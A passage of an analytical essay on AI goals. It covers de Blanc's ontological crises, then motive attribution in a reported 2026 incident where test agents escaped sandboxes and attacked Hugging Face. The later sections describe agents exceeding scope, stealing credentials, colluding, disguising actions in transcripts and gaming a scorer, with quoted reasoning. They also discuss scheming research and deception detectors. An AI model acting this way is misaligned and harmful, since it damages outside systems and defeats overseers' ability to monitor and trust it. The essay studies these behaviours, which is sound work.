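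de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked how an artificial agent could get through such a crisis. His first example is an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. Its programmers could have avoided the problem by giving it goals about its own sensory inputs. De Blanc rejects this because we usually want an agent to change the world, not its readings.

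He assumes that both models have a finite number of states. The old model has a utility function *U*, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. The agent needs a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with different probabilities. The utility of a new state *s* is then

*U*(new)(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · *U*(*o*), added up over all the old states *o*.

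To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should let either model stand in for the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent could translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. Let *T*ˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states after action *x*, and let *A* be the table of probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent minimises

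Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero when they match. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the terms with *A*, but de Blanc's description of the method matches the version above.)

His worked example is a corridor. The agent thinks that the corridor has four places in a row and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five places. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from ten random starting points, and the best result was:

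| Place in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility, if the agent wanted old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, if the agent wanted old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The last row applies the same map to a different goal. An agent that wanted the third of four places should now prefer the fourth of five, and would get about half as much from the third. This result is less obviously right, because the agent might have cared about being two steps from the left-hand end.

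De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that it would start a discussion. The method would also take too much computation for large models. A more basic objection is that some map always fits best, even if nothing in the new model matches the old concept.

In one example, an agent lives in an old house and wants the ghosts there to be happy. It can open or shut the windows, and it listens for moaning at night. Then it learns that there are no ghosts and that the moaning comes from the draught.

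| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| After shutting the windows | The ghosts are happy | The air is still |
| After opening the windows | The ghosts are unhappy | There is a draught |
| Chance of moaning with the windows shut | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of moaning with the windows open | 80% | 80% |

The two models have identical probability tables. If φ maps "the air is still" to "the ghosts are happy", and "there is a draught" to "the ghosts are unhappy", every divergence is zero. Although the agent never cared about draughts, it gives still air a utility of 1 and keeps the windows shut permanently.

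Rejecting any map that fits too badly, as Lewis required a referent to come near enough to fitting a theory, doesn't help here. The map for the ghosts fits perfectly, but the map for the corridor doesn't, because a model with four places can't exactly reproduce one with five. A strict limit would therefore reject the corridor and keep the ghosts.

The trouble comes from de Blanc's requirement that the map depend only on the structure of the models and not on how anybody labels their states. Newman objected to Russell that structure alone determines very little about what a theory describes. To do better, the agent would need some labels that keep their meaning through the change, such as "person", "dead" or "feels". It could then reject the map because still air doesn't feel anything. If no map preserves the labels that matter, the procedure should be able to return the answer that the goal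 has no object.

### Ghosts and ancestors

The ghosts come from *The Pointers Problem*, an Alignment Forum post about how an AI system could help people get what they value. People value things they infer rather than observe, such as the happiness of somebody they will never meet. They also want these things to be real, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that the other person, or the ghost, was happy. An AI that uses a person's own model of the world may make bad predictions, but the things the person values may not appear in a better model.

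A reply to the post argues that looking for a general way to match one model with another is a mistake, because the agent might not want the result. People have often lost things they valued when their picture of the world improved. The AI should learn how they would, on reflection, want it to handle such a loss, which may differ from how they actually react. Korman's default conditionals work similarly for words. They specify what "water" applies to if there turns out to be no water, and a goal could likewise include instructions for what to do if its object does not exist.

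Some goals need no special instructions for the case where their objects do not exist. A person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy, learn that there are none, and still want the same thing. The desire no longer gives them anything to do, but it is not defective. If an agent in the draughty house had this conditional goal, it could leave the windows open.

A conditional goal works less well when other values depend on the missing thing. Imagine a society that justifies nearly all its duties, from tending graves to telling the truth, by the happiness of ancestors who are believed to watch over the living. If people there stopped believing this, the conditional goal would leave them with almost no duties. They might accept that, keep the duties for other reasons, or decide that they had really wanted to honour their ancestors' memory. Different people would choose differently, and before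 the discovery many of them may have had no view about what to do, which would leave an AI system with no instructions to learn from them.

A comment on LessWrong's *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a milder case. The commenter stopped believing that the universe had a meaning and was depressed for about two weeks. It helped to decide that people care about things because of how their genes and atoms happen to work. That explains why the commenter still cared after losing the belief that was supposed to justify caring, but it doesn't provide anything new to care about.

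The same might be true of Marks's model. Suppose it learns that the Oxford study is fictional and that reward models don't give higher scores for chocolate. If it wants to do the things on the list, this doesn't affect its goal. If it wants to exploit the faults the study discovered, then under the conditional version of that goal it has nothing to exploit and can answer normally. But if it wants high scores from reward models, it has a reason to find out what they actually score highly.

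That last outcome is the worst for the developers, because the model would move from harmless invented faults to real ones. De Blanc's procedure could have the same effect, because it is meant to find a new object for an old goal. The procedure makes sense for an agent whose programmers chose its goal well, but it is dangerous for an agent with a goal that nobody wanted it to have. Researchers could find out which case they have by giving the model convincing evidence that the study was fake and then asking it for a French onion soup recipe.

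## A motive attributed to AI agents after a real intrusion

Marks and colleagues could tell when an auditor had found the objective because they had planted it themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents when about 700 of them escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators looking for a motive had no planted objective to check their answer against.

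The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of such incidents to ask what underlying "motives" drove the misbehaviour. The inverted commas leave open whether the agents had any. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on site for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by stealing answers.

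### A check that did not exist

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a program by using one specified weakness. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the flag can't be retrieved that way, which the benchmark's creators did not intend. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat.

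Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. They thought this wasn't enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check a transcript of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they had, but they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how it worked.

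The case therefore combines both kinds of absence. The transcript-reading scorer does not exist, just as Vulcan did not. The scorer's absence need not undermine the explanation, since Watson's beliefs about Vulcan explain his cellar even though there was no planet. But the agents' motive is much less certain than Watson's, since nobody doubts that he wanted to find something.

### What the investigators had to go on

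Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have. To study motive, they took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had a language model list every reason each agent gave.

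| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get the scorer's code, or information about or access to the scorer | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
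| To help other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent gave several reasons, so the first two rows hardly differ. But when the language model had to choose a main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues add that these two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the records to see how the scorer had treated them.

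Some of the agents' conduct fits a goal of getting past the scorer. One agent, which organised much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to beat, and sent other agents to check. They found no connection, and the first agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if the attack was a means to that goal. But its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of its budget.

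Other conduct suggests a wish to help. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some ran experiments that were likely to end their runs. In messages, recruiters pressed hesitant volunteers to keep their promises, arguing that the information would save hundreds of others. But many volunteers had already seen a flag and expected the scorer to fail them, so they thought they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still hoped to pass, dropped a similar experiment minutes before submitting because of the risk to its own task.

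The chains of thought also show that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, explaining, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. In three to six cases, an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

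Some evidence suggests that this reasoning was candid. Agents worked hard to disguise their actions in the transcripts but made no apparent effort to disguise their thoughts. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned that they did not need to, since OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. Candid reasoning can still be inaccurate, just as people often give sincere but mistaken explanations of why they did something.

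Wijk and colleagues state their conclusion cautiously, with good reason. They had no time to check the classifications behind the table. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made them, had also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. An internal research model accounted for the rest, and the investigators could not run it. The agreed scope excluded how that model's behaviour arose in training and what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Agents very probably wrote about the scorer more than any other subject when they joined, but the evidence that it motivated them is only suggestive.

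### OpenAI's account

In July, OpenAI described its models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune took this to mean that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own report thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do, fairly cautiously.

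OpenAI's phrase describes a goal, and Wijk and colleagues mostly describe how the agents pursued one, so both accounts could be true, though they differ over what the goal was. An agent that is sure its task is impossible can't sensibly try to solve it, but it can try to get a pass. Since many agents were sure of this and already had the flags, trying to get a pass fits what they did better than trying to solve the problem. A response to an article on the attack from the blog Planned Obsolescence offers a simpler version of OpenAI's reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide things and influence the evaluator, but this explanation works only if "complete" means "receive credit for".

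OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is more guarded about motive. It describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which attributes goals to the tasks but not to the models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also concluded that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If agents were already behaving this way in May, a wish to understand one benchmark's scorer can't be the whole explanation. They may already have had a more general goal, such as getting credit by any route, or a habit that training had rewarded.

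### Three readings of one choice

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't decide between such explanations. They divided an agent into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number for how much the agent wants each thing, and a planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which

*p*(*R*) = π.

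Suppose that an agent has a flag and two possible actions. It can submit the flag, or it can search for more information about the scorer. It searches. At least three pairs fit:

| Reading | What the planner does | *R*(search) | *R*(submit) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational agent that wants to search | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Search |
| An anti-rational agent with the opposite goal | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Search |
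| A planner with no goal | Picks "search" whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Search |

Watching the agent for longer doesn't show which reading is right. For any planner *p*, we can define an opposite planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so the second reading fits whenever the first does. The third always fits too, because its planner can contain the agent's response to every situation.

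It is tempting to choose the simplest reading. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails as well. Let *K* be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has *p* and *R* can compute the behaviour by running one on the other, so *K*(π) is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) plus a constant. Anyone who has the behaviour can build the planner with no goal by adding a short instruction to ignore the rewards. It follows that

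*K*(no goal) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

for every pair that fits, where *c* does not depend on the behaviour. A reading with a goal can therefore be simpler than the reading without one only by a fixed amount, however complicated the agent is. The second reading costs no more than a couple of minus signs.

An agent's written reasoning can't settle whether it has a goal, because writing is also behaviour. An agent with no goal might write about what it wants because it learned to write from people who wanted things. Using the reasoning as evidence of a motive assumes that it helps produce the agent's actions. Researchers with access to the model can test this by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes.

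Ruling out the third reading requires two assumptions. One is that a goal is a state inside the system, which can change while the planner stays the same. The other is that researchers have found this state, rather than grouped activations together because the grouping gives the result they want. If they then swap the two rewards in the table, an agent of the first or second kind will submit the flag, and an agent of the third kind will keep searching. Sen Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they moved the encoding of a task between programs.

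This experiment can't separate the first two readings, because both agents change their action. To separate them, we have to assume that the agent's planning generally serves its goals. This assumption is easy to accept here because, on Stalnaker's definition, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. The anti-rational agent in the table therefore wants to search, and the −1 beside "search" is wrong. The third reading is harder to dismiss, since "a large collection of trained habits" is a credible description of a language model.

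### Chimpanzees and scheming

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that researchers were too quick to read mental states into the behaviour of AI systems. They criticised research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend, and compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", her trainers thought she might have coined a name for it, though she could have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences, later studied the recordings and found that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers.

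Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in work on scheming. It relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and assumed its conclusion by describing models with words like "pretend".

Researchers who study scheming can reply that they use mental words as shorthand for patterns of behaviour that are dangerous whatever causes them. This is fair as long as they predict only what the pattern supports. They can also reply that AI systems, unlike the chimpanzee Washoe, have produced pages of English explaining their plans. This reply is weaker than it looks, because language models learn from human explanations of human plans and would produce similar text for many different reasons.

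Some of the criticism doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, because nobody staged it to see whether the agents would misbehave, and hundreds of agents did much the same thing. Other criticisms still apply. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, so they paraphrased the rest, and several paraphrases include the label "[Excitement]", which is already an interpretation. A language model selected most of the passages they read. A useful control would compare agents whose tasks were possible with agents whose tasks were not. If both groups joined the attack equally often after finding the message board, despair over an impossible task would explain little, and imitation of other agents would explain more.

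### Labelling a lie

A detector that recognised deception from a model's activations would let researchers avoid relying on the model's behaviour, which is unreliable evidence. To test one, they need examples already labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that such examples barely exist. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A correct label therefore depends on what the model believed and intended, both of which are in dispute.

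Smith and his co-authors borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without considering what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. To place the dog on this scale, we could test whether it tries something else when the owner becomes sceptical.

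The same doubt arises with a language model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for disfavouring applicants of some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning their nationality. It learned to describe those applicants in more critical language. The model might have been following a plan to get past the monitor, or it might just have had a reflex to write harshly about certain people, so a researcher who called this strategic deception would be guessing.

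Role-play is another source of wrong labels. In a prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described snapping to attention and hiding its nerves, then assured him that they were. The benchmark would count this answer as dishonest because the prompt mentions a security incident. But writing a character's lie, as a novelist does, isn't lying. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

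A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and his co-authors told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make it admit otherwise. But after a MASK prompt, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its real identity. To check whether Gemini was only obeying them about Qwen, they tried the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen", which didn't have the same effect. A model that has come to believe it is Qwen is wrong when it gives that name, but it isn't deceiving anyone. A researcher who took its usual answer as its belief would mislabel this as a lie.

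Researchers who look for statements the model knows are false don't need to know its intentions, but they still need to know its beliefs. They could instead label a transcript as deceptive when the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Those labels are usually clear, but any deception the model didn't write about will be labelled honest. A detector could then score perfectly just by recognising talk about deception.

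The Hugging Face transcripts could supply examples for such a test, but only ones where the agent wrote its intention down. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some stated that they wanted to fool the scorer. The label can still apply even though the scorer never read transcripts, because the definition requires only an attempt.

Even in this material, the labels were sometimes uncertain. One agent gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description. The AI system that first reviewed the change did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second reviewer thought even that account might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the others on the message board and may have thought it had the owner's approval too. Wijk and colleagues regard the act as plainly deceptive,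 and the stolen credentials make that the natural reading. Still, the second reviewer was right to ask what the agent believed when it wrote the description.

### If there was no motive

Suppose the agents had no goal, but training had left them with a tendency to join in whatever cheating is going on when they are given an impossible task and can reach one another. Much of what people want to say about the incident would still be true.

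| | Needs only a disposition | Needs a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Similar agents in a similar test will do similar things | Agents that learn the scorer checks only the flag will submit it and stop |
| **Warning** | Another company's systems could suffer next time | Agents may look for a new route when someone closes the old one |
| **Remedy** | Separate the agents, remove impossible tasks, watch for break-outs | Tell the agents truthfully how the scorer works |

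Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Those signs were enough reason to expect more of the same behavior, even without a theory of what the models wanted.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several remedies. Stronger isolation and faster incident response make sense whether the agents have a goal or only a habit. So does monitoring chains of thought, as long as agents keep writing about break-outs before attempting them, though an agent with a goal might learn to stop writing about them. The effect of further alignment training depends most on which explanation is right. If the agents have a habit, penalising it should weaken it, at least in situations like those in the training. If they want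 credit by any route, penalising one route may leave that want in place and teach them to avoid the route only when they expect to be caught.

A disposition contrasts with a goal only if the disposition is narrow. If agents would also drop the attack once it stopped being useful, switch methods when one failed, and give up an easy cheat that would lower their score, an interpretationist would say they had the goal of a high score. A representationalist would have to examine the internal states of the model running the agents. For most of the agents in the attack, OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers.
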